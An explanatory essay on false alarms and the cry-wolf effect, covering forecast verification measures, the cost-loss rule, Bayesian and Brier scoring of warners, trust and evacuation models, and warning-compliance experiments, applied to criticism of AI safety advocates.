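# False alarms, the cry-wolf effect and the backlash against AI safety advocates

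## What counts as a false alarm

A false alarm is a warning after which the event warned of does not occur, as when burnt toast sets off a smoke detector or a siren sounds and no tornado follows. When earlier false alarms make people trust later warnings less, or respond to them less, researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, after Aesop's fable of the shepherd boy whose neighbours stopped coming when he called. Weather services have long worried about it. AI safety advocates are people and groups who publicly warn of severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence and call for measures against it. More recently, critics have accused them of crying wolf, arguing that new AI systems keep appearing without the catastrophe they warned of.

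Whether a warning was a mistake depends on how probable the disaster was at the time, how burdensome the precaution was and how much harm it would have prevented. The outcome alone doesn't establish any of these. Some warnings were mistakes when no disaster followed, but critics who complain of false alarms assume that all of them were.

### Four outcomes

A warning either goes out or does not, and the event either happens or does not. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, set out the four combinations that the US National Weather Service uses to judge its forecasters:

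| | Event occurs | Event does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Hit | False alarm |
| **No warning** | Missed event | All clear |

Two measures of performance follow from the table:

false alarm ratio = false alarms / (hits + false alarms)

probability of detection = hits / (hits + missed events)

Suppose ten tornadoes strike a region. Forecasters warn of eight of them and also issue 24 warnings for tornadoes that never occur. Their probability of detection is 8/10, or 80%. Their false alarm ratio is 24/32, or 75%, which is roughly the real figure for American tornado warnings. Forecasters who wait until they are nearly certain will issue fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes.

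Neither formula includes all clears, but a third measure, the false alarm *rate*, does. It divides false alarms by all the occasions on which the event did not happen. If the ten tornadoes came out of 1,000 storms, the same forecasters have a false alarm rate of 24/990, or about 2.4%, compared with a false alarm ratio of 75%. The two measures cause a good deal of confusion, even among meteorologists. *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), a correction by Barnes and colleagues to their own paper *False Alarms and Close Calls* (2007), reports that 10 of 26 articles using the terms in American Meteorological Society journals used them inconsistently with the accepted definitions.

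### When a warning is worth heeding

Neither measure shows whether people did well to act on the warnings. For that we need costs. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces the standard calculation back to the meteorologist Ångström in 1922, and it is short. A precaution costs C, whether or not the event comes. Without the precaution, people lose L if the event comes and nothing if it does not. Now take all the occasions on which the event has probability p. Acting costs C every time. Not acting costs pL on average. Acting is therefore the cheaper policy whenever pL is greater than C, that is, whenever

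p > C/L.

Under the cost-loss rule, a precaution is worth taking when the probability of the event exceeds the precaution's cost divided by the loss it would prevent.

If a precaution costs $1 and prevents a disaster that would cost $100, it is worth taking whenever the chance of disaster is above 1%. Suppose each warning has a 2% chance of coming true. Over a hundred warnings, people who act every time spend $100 and avert two disasters on average, which saves them $200. They come out $100 ahead, even though about 98 of the warnings look false. If the chance were only 0.5%, the same $100 of precautions would save $50 on average, and people would do better not to take them.

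Low thresholds are common in practice. Richardson collects estimates of C/L from several trades: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. A road authority with a ratio of 0.125 should send out its lorries when the chance of ice is one in eight, even though most such trips will prove unnecessary. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* applies similar reasoning to earthquake alerts. An alert system has no use unless a missed alert is worse than a false one, so every user must tolerate some false alerts, and those who can tolerate many should set the threshold very low.

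The rule also explains much of the fear that seems excessive. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, imagines an animal that hears a noise a lion might have made. Fleeing burns 100 calories, and an attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000. The animal should therefore flee whenever the probability of a lion is above 1%, and at that threshold 99 flights in 100 will be false alarms. Nesse regards such false alarms as normal for a sound defence, and he counts panic attacks among them. He adds that the more clearly an animal can tell lions from wind, the fewer false alarms it needs for the same safety.

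*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the calculation to Aesop's fable. Six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10 an hour, so C is $60. A wolf takes three sheep worth $200 each, so L is $600. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10% likely, even though as many as nine in ten shouts may be false. The villagers stopped responding after two or three. On these figures they were partly at fault, though this ignores the fact that the boy was lying.

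With a threshold of 10%, nine in ten is the upper limit on the share of false alarms, because only the least likely warnings worth giving will fail that often. Warnings given at higher probabilities fail less often and lower the overall ratio. If the forecast probabilities are spread evenly between zero and one, Roulston and Smith's formula gives a false alarm ratio of 45% at that threshold.

The calculation assumes that the precaution averts the whole loss, as NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* states. If the precaution in the first example averted only half of it, the threshold would double to 2% and the hundred warnings would break even. An argument for acting on a warning therefore has to show both that the danger is real and that the proposed measure works.

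### Grace's argument, and who pays for the alarm

Katja Grace, who writes on the risks of AI, applies this arithmetic to the AI debate in *How much should the ideal person cry wolf*. She argues that if a wolf attack is a hundred times worse than an alarm, up to 99 false alarms are worth it to stop one attack. People had asked her whether AI safety advocates had cried wolf about an earlier version of GPT, OpenAI's language model. She knew of nobody who had, but she came to think that just saying so was a bad answer, because it accepts the premise that even one unfulfilled warning is shameful. When people accept that premise, those who see a real risk keep quiet for fear of using up their one permitted alarm, and nobody gives a warning until the danger is undeniable.

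Grace acknowledges that most low-probability warnings don't come true even when the warner has the odds right, and that an alarmist can use this as an excuse indefinitely. To hold warners accountable, she proposes collecting long track records of a person's or movement's predictions and scoring them properly.

One reader's reply exposes a gap in the argument. The shepherd may think answering an alarm is a hundredth as bad as a wolf attack, while his neighbours, who have to do the running, think it is a tenth as bad. By the twentieth false alarm, it is then still rational for him to raise the alarm and rational for them to ignore it. C/L depends on who must act. Richardson makes the same point about weather forecasts, where each user has his own threshold. A company that would bear the cost of delaying a product and a citizen who would suffer the harm from a disaster can agree on the disaster's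 probability and still disagree about whether the warning deserved a response.

Roulston and Smith model whether warners should hold back to preserve their credibility. They assume that when a warner lowers the probability threshold for issuing a warning, he covers more events but a smaller share of people comply. In their simplest version, the share who comply equals the threshold, forecast probabilities are spread evenly between zero and one, and precautions cost almost nothing. The plain cost-loss rule would then have him warn at almost any probability, but the best threshold in the model is 1/√3, or about 58%. This happens to be close to the 60% that the UK Met Office used for early warnings of severe weather.

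This case for reticence is weaker than it looks. The model assumes a cry-wolf effect rather than demonstrating one, and Roulston and Smith say the true relation between thresholds and compliance is poorly understood. When they make high-probability forecasts rare and listeners very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold cuts the expected cost by less than 5%. Such listeners respond only to near-certain forecasts, which hardly ever come for rare events, so a forecaster who saves his credibility for one gains little. Roulston and Smith would rather have forecasters publish the probability and let each listener choose a threshold.

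### Five things that people call crying wolf

People ordinarily use "false alarm" more loosely than the forecasters' table defines it. Trainor and colleagues telephoned 804 American households between 2008 and 2010, soon after tornadoes or tornado warnings in their counties, and asked them to describe a false alarm. About 41% described a warning that had good grounds but did not come true. Another 35% described a warning without good grounds, and a few of these said that the forecasters had lied. Only 11% of the sample responded, so the percentages are rough. Both groups meant a predicted event that didn't happen, but they differed over blame, which is also the subject of much of the quarrel over failed warnings. People use the term for at least five different situations.

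Aesop's boy knew there was no wolf when he raised the alarm. His shout gave the villagers no information about wolves, and they were right to trust him less. Some of those who replied to Grace would use the phrase "crying wolf" only for lies like his.

When a forecaster honestly gives a 10% chance of flooding, a dry week doesn't show that the warning was wrong. Only a long series of such warnings can show whether floods follow about 10% of them. But the probability is often dropped before the warning reaches the public, and people who heard only "flood" will remember that no flood came.

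Some events are milder than the warner feared or happen slightly outside the warned area. The National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as a false alarm unless a tornado touches down inside the warned area during the warned period, so a warning followed by a tornado in the next county counts the same as one followed by clear skies. In *False Alarms and Close Calls*, Barnes and colleagues argued that classifying every warning as right or wrong gives forecasters no credit for close calls, and they proposed a continuum of accuracy instead. Trainor and colleagues use the continuum to separate real blunders from predictions that failed through ordinary uncertainty. The continuum is fairer to forecasters, but it also lets a warner claim partial success after any outcome, unless he said beforehand how severe an event would have to be to count.

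A heeded warning may also prevent the event. If the villagers run out shouting and the wolf leaves unseen, they find only the boy and an undisturbed flock. Another of Grace's readers observes that less informed people are then likely to accuse the warner of crying wolf anyway. This is the preparedness paradox, in which successful prevention makes the danger look smaller than it was because little harm follows. In the example above, two warnings in a hundred visibly came true. If prevention had left no trace, all hundred would have looked false, even though the warner saved his neighbours 200. But a warner who was wrong can also claim to have prevented harm. To tell the two apart, we need evidence about the danger from another source, such as what happened in a neighbouring village that didn't respond.

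Finally, the event may not yet be due. Nobody can count a warning about 2040 as a false alarm in 2026. A warning with no date never falls due, and one reader of Grace's post cynically concluded that a warner who wants to be believed should not give one. Another replied that listeners treat such a forecaster as useless from the start and never have reason to change their minds. A warner who names a later date after the first passes without the event has still raised a false alarm about the first, whatever happens by the second.

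### Disasters that can happen only once

The cost-loss rule depends on repeated decisions. Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, restates Thompson and Brier's 1955 version of it as the policy that minimises expense over a long run of similar decisions. An orchard owner who follows it will lose some crops and waste some fuel, but over many springs he will save money overall. A society facing a disaster that would end it cannot count on such long-run savings, because it might not survive to make later decisions.

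One response is to be more cautious than the rule requires. Carter considers an operator with little capital, whom a few early losses would ruin. Such an operator should protect himself more often than the C/L rule requires, and accept a higher average expense to stay in business. The same applies even more strongly to a society that could not absorb even one loss. Richardson extends the reasoning to users who care about more than average expense by replacing money with utility, a measure of how much an outcome matters to the person who suffers it. The reasoning then also applies to a single decision, and a ruinous loss counts for far more than the money lost.

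Taken far enough, this reasoning justifies too much. If the possible loss is a million times larger than the loss from taking the precaution, a probability just over one in a million is enough to justify the precaution, and a great many stories could be given a probability of that size. The decision then depends on a very small probability that nobody has measured. Precautions can also require far more than an hour of six villagers' time, such as giving up a useful technology.

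An orchard owner whose forecaster repeatedly gives a 5% chance of frost can check the forecasts by counting the frosts. Nobody can do this for a disaster that would end the series of forecasts, because the record before it contains no hits whether the warner is right or wrong. Every warning whose deadline has passed has been a false alarm, so the false alarm ratio is 100% in both cases. That record is therefore not evidence for or against the warner.

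In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay on the website of their AI company Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse people who warn that AI will destroy the world of making unfalsifiable claims. The criticism has force for the final event, since nobody would be left to check the prediction. It has less force against a warning that implies smaller events along the way, such as lesser accidents of the same kind, near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not, through luck or a late intervention), or AI systems gaining particular abilities by particular dates. People who give such warnings can be publicly wrong about these earlier events and lose credibility as a result.

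## How much credibility an unfulfilled warning should cost

How much credibility a warner should lose depends on how confident he was. If no disaster happens, a warner who gave it a 90% chance should lose more than one who gave it 10% and so expected it not to happen. To measure the loss, a listener can compare the warner with a rival, such as a sceptic who thinks the danger is smaller. The listener starts with some odds that the warner rather than the sceptic is right. By Bayes' rule, he multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio after each new observation. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the warner is right, divided by its probability if the sceptic is right.

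### A gradual loss and a sudden one

Suppose the warner puts the chance of disaster at 10% a year and the sceptic puts it at 1%. A year passes quietly. The warner gave that outcome a probability of 0.90 and the sceptic gave it 0.99, so the warner's odds shrink by a factor of 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. Five quiet years multiply them by

(0.90/0.99)^5 ≈ 0.62.

A listener who began by thinking the warner and the sceptic equally likely to be right should now give the warner a 38% chance. At this rate, the odds in the warner's favour would take about 25 years to fall tenfold. A single disaster would then reverse nearly all of that loss, because the warner thought it ten times as likely as the sceptic did.

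Suppose a warner said there was a 90% chance of disaster by a fixed date, a sceptic said 10%, and the date passed without a disaster. The warner had given that outcome a 10% chance and the sceptic 90%, so the odds that the warner is right should fall by a factor of nine. A listener who was 50% confident in the warner should now be 10% confident. If both make the same forecasts for a later date and it also passes without a disaster, the listener's confidence should drop to about 1%.

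Both warnings were false alarms, but the confident warner loses almost as much credibility from one failure as the cautious warner loses from 25 quiet years. A listener who heard only that disaster was coming can't tell how much credibility the warner should lose. Critics will tend to remember the prediction as confident, while the warner will tend to remember it as tentative, and only a probability stated beforehand can settle who is right.

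The penalty should also apply only to the forecast that failed, not to everyone who feared the same event. Another warner who had said 20% by the same date would lose little credibility, because the quiet outcome would multiply his odds against the sceptic by 0.80/0.90, or 0.89. Precautions reduce the penalty too. If people responded to the 10% warning with measures that halved both the warner's and the sceptic's estimates of the risk, five quiet years would multiply the warner's odds by 0.79 instead of 0.62.

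The same arithmetic applies to the suspicion that the shepherd is lying. A liar's alarms are always false, and those of an honest shepherd who shouts at a 10% chance of a wolf are false nine times in ten. Three false alarms therefore multiply the odds that he is honest by 0.9 cubed, or 0.73. If he had claimed to be 90% sure each time, three false alarms would multiply those odds by 0.1 cubed, or 0.001.

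### Scoring a whole record

The usual measure for a long series of forecasts is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. When the 90% warning fails, the warner scores 0.9², or 0.81, and the sceptic who said 10% scores 0.01. If the disaster had happened, their scores would have been reversed. A forecaster who says 50% about everything always scores 0.25.

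Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, prove that the Brier score is "proper", meaning that a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability. This prevents gaming, but it doesn't make the score informative about rare events. Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, compares two forecasters of an event that happens one time in ten. One always says 0% and averages 0.1, while the other always says 25% and averages 0.1125. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster who called the event impossible gets the better score.

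Serafini and colleagues' analysis explains the result. When the true probability is below one half, a forecast of zero outscores any forecast more than twice the true probability. Their example is a true probability of 0.1%, close to what seismologists estimated for a strong earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck. At that probability, a forecaster who always says "never" will on average outscore one who says 0.3%, even though only the second has warned anyone of the danger.

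Jewson would replace the Brier score with the likelihood, which is the probability of everything that then happened, calculated from a forecaster's numbers. The forecaster who said 0% gets a likelihood of zero as soon as the event occurs, and can never recover. Dividing one forecaster's likelihood by another's gives the likelihood ratio again. This measure favours the 25% forecaster only if the event has happened at least once, not in every sample, as Jewson claims. A one-in-ten event has a 35% chance of never happening in ten trials, in which case the forecaster who said 0% has a perfect record.

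The deeper problem is a shortage of data. Serafini and colleagues give formulas for the average difference between two forecasters' scores and for how much that difference varies by chance. By these formulas, if the warner who says 10% a year is exactly right, his average lead in Brier score over the sceptic who says 1% is 0.0081, while the difference in a single year has a standard deviation of 0.054. It would take nearly 180 years for his expected lead to reach twice its standard error, a common test for telling skill from luck. Scoring by the logarithm of the likelihood would shorten this to about 100 years. They recommend reporting the uncertainty and not ranking the forecasters when the data can't separate them, which would be the case for most warnings of rare disasters.

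Scoring only selected forecasts can also spoil the comparison. According to *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), the public often examines forecasts only after an extreme event, which makes always predicting calamity a good strategy. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that nobody checks an exaggerated forecast unless disaster comes, and then the forecaster looks brilliant. Critics who examine only failed warnings create the opposite incentive, because a forecaster can then protect his reputation by never warning.

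### When listeners respond less

People may respond less after false alarms, whether or not Bayes' rule justifies it. If they do, a service that detects more disasters can protect fewer people. For example, a flood service might warn of 60% of floods and seldom raise a false alarm. If 90% of people acted on its warnings, it would protect 54% of those in danger. A more sensitive service might warn of 80% of floods, but if its false alarms reduced compliance to 60%, it would protect only 48%. It would protect more people than the first service only if compliance stayed above 67.5%.

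Roulston and Smith's simplest model put the best warning threshold at 58%. In their more general version, the share of people who comply equals the threshold raised to a power that represents their intolerance of false alarms. Everyone always complies if the power is zero, and a power of one gives the simplest model.

Raising the threshold helps most when precautions are cheap, high-probability forecasts are common and people are only mildly intolerant, with a power of about 0.2. If the precaution costs a hundredth of the loss, the cost-loss rule sets the threshold at 1%, and the formula gives 40% compliance. At the best threshold, about 30%, compliance rises to 79%. The warnings still cover 91% of events, since few events follow forecasts below 30%, and the expected cost falls by more than half. When a precaution costs half the loss it prevents, adjusting the threshold helps little.

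In the model, compliance depends only on the threshold, so a village that has just responded to three false alarms will respond to the next warning exactly as it did before. Roulston and Smith acknowledge that compliance may depend on recent false alarms and on what the neighbours do.

### A model in which trust rises and falls

Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2022), in *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, put that history into a simulation of a town on a river. Each year the model draws the river's highest flow at random and produces an imperfect forecast of it. If the forecast probability that the water will top the levee exceeds a chosen threshold, the town receives a warning. Collective trust, T, is a number between 0 and 1, and it changes according to the outcome:

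| Outcome this year | Trust next year |
|---|---|
| Hit | T + h |
| Missed event | T − m |
| False alarm | T − f |
| All clear | T |

Most runs use 0.1 for each of h, m and f. If a step would take trust above 1 or below 0, the model sets it to 1 or 0.

The town's preparedness is the average of its trust and its memory of past floods. Memory jumps after a damaging flood, then loses half its strength in about 25 years. After a correct warning, a fully prepared town suffers 20% of the damage it would have suffered without the warning, a half-prepared town 45%, and a wholly unprepared town all of it.

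In one simulated run, a string of false alarms between years 430 and 440 depletes the town's trust. The forecasters correctly warn of a severe flood in year 452, but the town suffers more damage than in an older version of the model where preparedness depends on memory alone. If precautions cost nothing, forecasters in the older version should warn at almost any probability of a flood, but in the version with trust they should warn only above a fairly high probability, because each false alarm makes the next flood more damaging.

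Trust matters most in towns behind high levees. Floods there are rare, so memory of them fades and forecasters get few chances to earn trust by correctly warning of one. When Sawada and colleagues make a false alarm reduce trust by 0.8 instead of 0.1, the best threshold for issuing a warning rises. The best threshold depends more on how harshly people judge false alarms and missed events when forecasts are more accurate, but in these runs it stays within the range where the forecasts perform well by ordinary meteorological measures. They therefore advise improving the forecasts before adjusting for trust.

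These townspeople are harsher than the reasonable listener. After a false alarm, they lose the same amount of trust in the forecasters whether the stated chance of flooding was 41% or 99%, and their trust doesn't rise in quiet years when the forecasters rightly gave no warning. At 0.1 a step, the tornado forecasters described earlier, with eight hits, 24 false alarms and two missed events, would gain 0.8 and lose 2.6. Trust in them would sink towards zero even if every warning had been worth heeding.

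Sawada and colleagues concede that data do not fully support the trust equation and that whether the cry-wolf effect exists in weather disasters is still debated. The simulation shows what would happen if trust followed that equation. It also suggests that the effect could be hard to find, because losses change little near the best threshold. A comparison between regions whose forecasters have all chosen sensible thresholds might therefore miss a real effect.

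### A game between an authority and an evacuee

People may also ignore a warning without having lived through any false alarms, because they know the warner is too quick to issue warnings. Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi (2019), in *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation*, model this as a game. An authority sees a signal from an imperfect detector and decides whether to order an evacuation. The evacuee sees only the order, but he knows how good the detector is and what an evacuation costs the authority. He uses this to work out how probable the threat is, then decides whether to leave.

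Their numerical example fails at a detector accuracy of 80%, where the formula gives a probability of about 39 for an evacuation order, though a probability cannot exceed 1. An invented example that meets the formula's conditions shows the mechanism better. In it, the threat is real 10% of the time and the detector is right 80% of the time. An evacuee who stays when the threat is real suffers a harm of 100. Leaving avoids that harm but causes him a harm of 20, so he will leave only if he thinks the threat is at least 20% likely. The authority loses 1 by giving the order and another 1 if he leaves, so it wants him to leave whenever the threat is more than 2% likely.

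If the detector signals a threat, the probability of a real one is 31%, and both the authority and the evacuee want an evacuation. If it signals safety, the probability is 2.7%, and the authority still wants the evacuee to leave, but he would rather stay. If the evacuee always obeyed, the authority would be tempted to order an evacuation after every signal. The order would then carry no information, so the evacuee's estimate of the threat would return to 10%, and he would stay.

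The game's equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, lies between these extremes. The authority gives the order after every threat signal and about 22% of safe ones, which lowers the probability of a real threat, given an order, to exactly 20%. At that probability the evacuee is indifferent between leaving and staying, and he leaves 59% of the time. Rigos and colleagues regard this partial compliance as the cry-wolf effect, although the game is played only once, so the evacuee has no earlier false alarms to remember and discounts the order because of the authority's motives.

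Better detection restores compliance. If the detector is right 90% of the time, a safe signal lowers the probability of a threat to 1.2%, and the authority no longer wants an evacuation. It gives the order only after threat signals, and the evacuee, knowing this, always obeys. Raising the authority's cost of giving the order has the same effect. If that cost is 2 instead of 1, evacuation is worthwhile only when the probability of a threat is above 3%, so the authority stops giving the order after safe signals. Rigos and colleagues call this remedy wasteful compared with a better detector, because the cost does nothing except make the evacuee believe the order.

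With the costlier order and the original detector, 69% of evacuation orders are still false alarms, but everyone obeys them because the 31% chance that an order is correct is above the evacuee's threshold of 20%. The cause of non-compliance in this model is a conflict of interest between the person who gives the warning and the person who has to act on it.

### Disasters without repeated trials

The flood model depends most heavily on repetition. If the disaster can happen only once, there are no correct warnings to earn trust from, so in the model trust can only fall. Sawada and colleagues start one simulated town with trust at 0.77. Eight false alarms would reduce it to zero, however well founded the warnings were. Roulston and Smith's adjustment also needs a long run of forecasts, so that forecasters can learn how often they give each probability.

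The evacuation game doesn't have to be repeated, but it assumes that both sides know how likely the threat is and how accurate the detector is. People normally learn these things from experience with many earlier threats. Without that experience, an authority and an evacuee can disagree about how accurate the detector is, and an improvement to the detector that the evacuee can't check won't persuade him to leave.

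The likelihood ratio is less demanding, because a single dated forecast is enough. But it becomes doubtful when the disaster would kill the listener. On one view, he could only ever have observed quiet years, whoever was right, so the ratio is 1 and his survival is not evidence either way. On the other view, his survival counts against the warner because it was less probable if the warner was right, even though nobody could have observed the alternative. The choice of view matters little for a warner who said 10% a year, since five quiet years reduce the odds that he is right by at most 38%. For one who said 90% by a fixed date, the odds fall ninefold on the second view and stay the same on the first.

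If a warner has no track record but gives up money or position to raise the alarm, listeners have some reason to think he believes it. Evacuees can draw the same inference about officials who issue an expensive evacuation order. But listeners can't tell from his sacrifice whether he is good at detecting danger.

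## What false alarms do to trust in experiments

The simulated townspeople in Sawada and colleagues' model lose trust after every false alarm because the modellers wrote that into the equations. Experimenters can test whether real people behave this way by giving similar groups different numbers of false alarms and comparing what they do next. In experiments, people do respond less to warnings that are often false, but the effect ranges from slight to almost total. Where it is largest, ignoring the warnings was often sensible.

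### Cancelled electric shocks

To study false alarms, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened people with an electric shock, cancelled it, and then threatened them again to see whether they reacted less. In these experiments, reported in *Cry Wolf* (1984), he measured both their fear and whether they took the chance to protect themselves. In a related experiment in 1971, Hess and Breznitz measured fear by recording the heart rates of 96 people who waited six minutes for a shock they could not avoid.

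In one version, participants received three successive warnings over the three minutes before the shock and could protect themselves at any time. Most who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz found that false alarms affected protective behaviour as well as fear, and he then put participants under time pressure to try to separate the two.

A threatened shock is more frightening than a game played for pennies. But a participant whose shock is cancelled learns that the experimenter makes threats without carrying them out. He may react less to the next threat because, like the villagers in the fable, he no longer trusts the person making it. If so, his reaction is poor evidence of how people respond to honest forecasters who are sometimes wrong.

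### Operators who ignore alarms

Later researchers replaced the shock with unreliable machines. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments in Berlin with 256 participants. In the first, 56 students worked in the simulated control room of a chemical plant. They calculated orders for chemicals while a monitoring system checked containers of the finished product. When a red light signalled a fault, they had to decide whether to send the container back. The false alarm ratio was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the group. After a practice session, the experimenters told the students exactly how reliable their alarms were.

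When 10% or 30% of alarms were false, participants responded to almost every alarm. When 90% were false, they ended up responding to only about 16%. These averages combine two main ways of coping. Of the 35 people whose alarms were false at least half the time, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten. Another 16 responded to some alarms, at a rate that rose with the alarms' reliability. Psychologists call this probability matching, although most of these people responded somewhat more often than exact matching would require. The remaining three responded to every alarm.

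The people who ignored the alarms made the better choice. A correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so responding gained points on average only if more than half the alarms were true. When 30% were true, a participant who ignored them all would be right 70% of the time. Participants in that group who answered some alarms and ignored others responded to 47% of them, and since they couldn't tell true alarms from false ones, they could expect to be right only about 51% of the time. Ignoring alarms also left more time for the other task, and the groups with the least reliable alarms completed more orders.

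This is a cry-wolf effect in the sense that false alarms reduced the response, but it could happen without anyone feeling deceived. The same students might still leave the building for a fire alarm that was right 30% of the time, because leaving would be the right choice under the cost-loss rule.

In the other three experiments, participants could check an alarm against the plant's data before deciding. This greatly reduced the cry-wolf effect, even when checking took more effort, though the result depended on their other workload. An alarm that is usually false can still be a good reason to check. Driving research also suggests that a warning made less useful by false alarms can still help. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, cite simulator studies in which drivers braked sooner with warnings that had a false alarm rate above 20% than with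 no warnings.

### Salting the roads

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested the effect on 354 psychology students, who played the part of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night in play money, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so by the cost-loss rule the students should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%.

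The game lasted 60 nights, 18 of them freezing. Everyone saw a temperature forecast, and all but a control group also received advice from a computer on whether to salt. LeClerc and Joslyn varied the false alarm ratio by changing how probable a freeze had to be before the computer recommended salt:

| Chance of freezing needed for advice to salt | Nights with that advice | False alarms | False alarm ratio | Freezes missed | Compliance score |
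|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 68% | 0 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 53% | 11 | 1.00 |

The compliance score compares participants' decisions with those of the control group. A score of 1.00 means the advice made no difference, and a higher score means people followed it.

Raising the false alarm ratio from 64% to 68% significantly reduced compliance, but lowering it from 64% to 60% had almost no effect. Two accounts of the result differ because they describe different comparisons, and both are correct. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reported a significant cry-wolf effect, whereas the paper's abstract states that slightly lowering the ratio did not significantly affect compliance.

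A four-point increase in the ratio mattered but a four-point decrease didn't, so the ratio alone can't explain the result. Students in the 68% group were advised to salt on 56 of 60 nights, and advice that rarely changes contains little information. They also received 11 more recommendations to salt than the 64% group. Following those would have cost $11,000 and prevented two penalties totalling $10,000, so some of the lost compliance was good judgement.

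People rated their trust in the forecasts highest when the false alarm ratio was lowest, yet the advice had no influence on them in that condition, probably because it had missed 11 of the 18 freezes. Someone who reduces false alarms by warning less often may therefore gain trust without making people more likely to act on the warnings. The result is also a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask people whether they trust a forecaster and assume they will behave accordingly.

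### Paying for protection after nine seasons

Advice in the salting task was always yes or no, which could hide a partial loss of confidence. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, instead asked people how much they would pay for protection. They recruited 2,000 UK residents online and gave each one 500 points, worth £5, in each of ten rounds. Each round represented a season that could be normal or extreme, and an extreme season would wipe out all 500 points. After seeing a forecast, participants named the most they would pay for full protection. At the end, the computer picked one season to count for real money and drew a price at random. Anyone who had offered at least that much bought protection at the drawn price, so nobody could gain by understating what protection was worth to them.

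Each forecast gave a probability of an extreme season and carried a warning if that probability was 60% or more. The experimenters assigned people in rotation, which they regard as close to random, to forecasts that were accurate, that raised many false alarms, or that missed many extreme seasons. Participants weren't told which kind they had and could learn it only from nine seasons of experience. In the tenth season all the forecasts were accurate, so any difference in what people offered came from their earlier experience. The average offers, in points, were:

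| Forecasts in the first nine seasons | Offer after a warning | Offer after no warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 | 170 |
| Many false alarms | 305 | 170 |
| Many missed events | 349 | 202 |

False alarms reduced what people would pay after a warning by 25 points, or about 8%. That is 0.20 standard deviations, conventionally a small effect. It is also small given the difference in accuracy. About 58% of warnings were false in the group with many false alarms, compared with about 25% in the accurate group. Someone who cared only about average winnings and judged by those nine seasons alone would have offered about 210 points in the first group and 370 in the second. Nine seasons are too few to learn a forecaster's accuracy precisely, so a reasonable person's offers would have differed by less than that, but the participants' offers hardly differed.

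Missed events had the opposite effect. People who had lived through them offered 32 points more when there was no warning, as one would expect if they had learned that no warning didn't mean no danger. They also offered 19 points more when there was a warning, although Hembach-Stunden and colleagues had predicted that they would distrust the whole system and offer less. This group had seen few warnings, and about four in five of those were false, a far higher share than in the group with many false alarms, whose offers fell. The people who had lived through missed events seem to have learned that the forecasts underestimated the danger.

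An exploratory analysis suggests that false alarms in the first three seasons reduced the final offer about as much as those in the last three, whereas recent missed events had more effect than old ones. The experimenters conclude that lost trust in a warning does not return, which is a strong claim to base on a task that took ten minutes on average.

Differences in the probability stated in the current forecast shifted offers by as much as 1.09 standard deviations, about five times the effect of either kind of past error. People who had seen many false alarms offered less than people who had seen accurate forecasts at every level of warning, but they raised their offers just as steeply when the stated chance of an extreme season went up.

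### Why stating the probability helps

In the salting task, some participants saw the chance of freezing alongside the advice. With the false alarm ratio at 64%, this raised the compliance score from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the expected cost of their decisions from about $1,050 a night to $991. The best possible result was $920. Salting every night would have cost $1,000, so students who had only the advice would have done better to ignore it and always salt. LeClerc and Joslyn point out that, unlike adding the probability, slightly reducing false alarms improved neither compliance nor decisions.

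Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, found a similar benefit in a simpler game with 240 students. In each of 100 rounds, players either paid to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens or took the risk. The loss happened half the time on average, so when protection cost 75 tokens it was usually better to take the risk. When the danger was high enough to justify paying, players with no forecast paid in 22% of rounds. Those given only advice to pay did so in 62%, those given only a probability in 88%, and those given both in 82%.

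Past errors help to explain the gap. Bolton and Katok estimate that each earlier wrong forecast lowered the odds that a player would follow a forecast calling for a change from the usual action, by about 9% if the player received only advice and by about 5% if the player could see the probability. Their count of wrong forecasts includes losses that came after advice to take the risk, so the estimates cover errors in general, not false alarms alone. In a second study they explained to players how the advice was worked out, but the explanation was not an effective substitute for showing the probability. Advice to pay that comes without a probability looks wrong whenever no loss follows, just as a flood warning without one does when no flood comes.

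Stating a low probability can discourage people from acting. In an earlier version of the salting task, people who saw only that the chance of freezing was around 20% salted less often than people who saw no probability, although salting was worth the money. They evidently thought 20% was too small to act on. Giving the advice together with the probability kept the benefit of the probability without this drawback. A warner who fears a 5% chance of disaster therefore has to state the probability and explain why it is high enough to act on.

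### From games to rare disasters

The groups in these experiments differed only in the warnings they received, so the experiments are good evidence that false alarms can cause people to respond less. However, they don't reliably show how much less people would respond to a warning of a real catastrophe.

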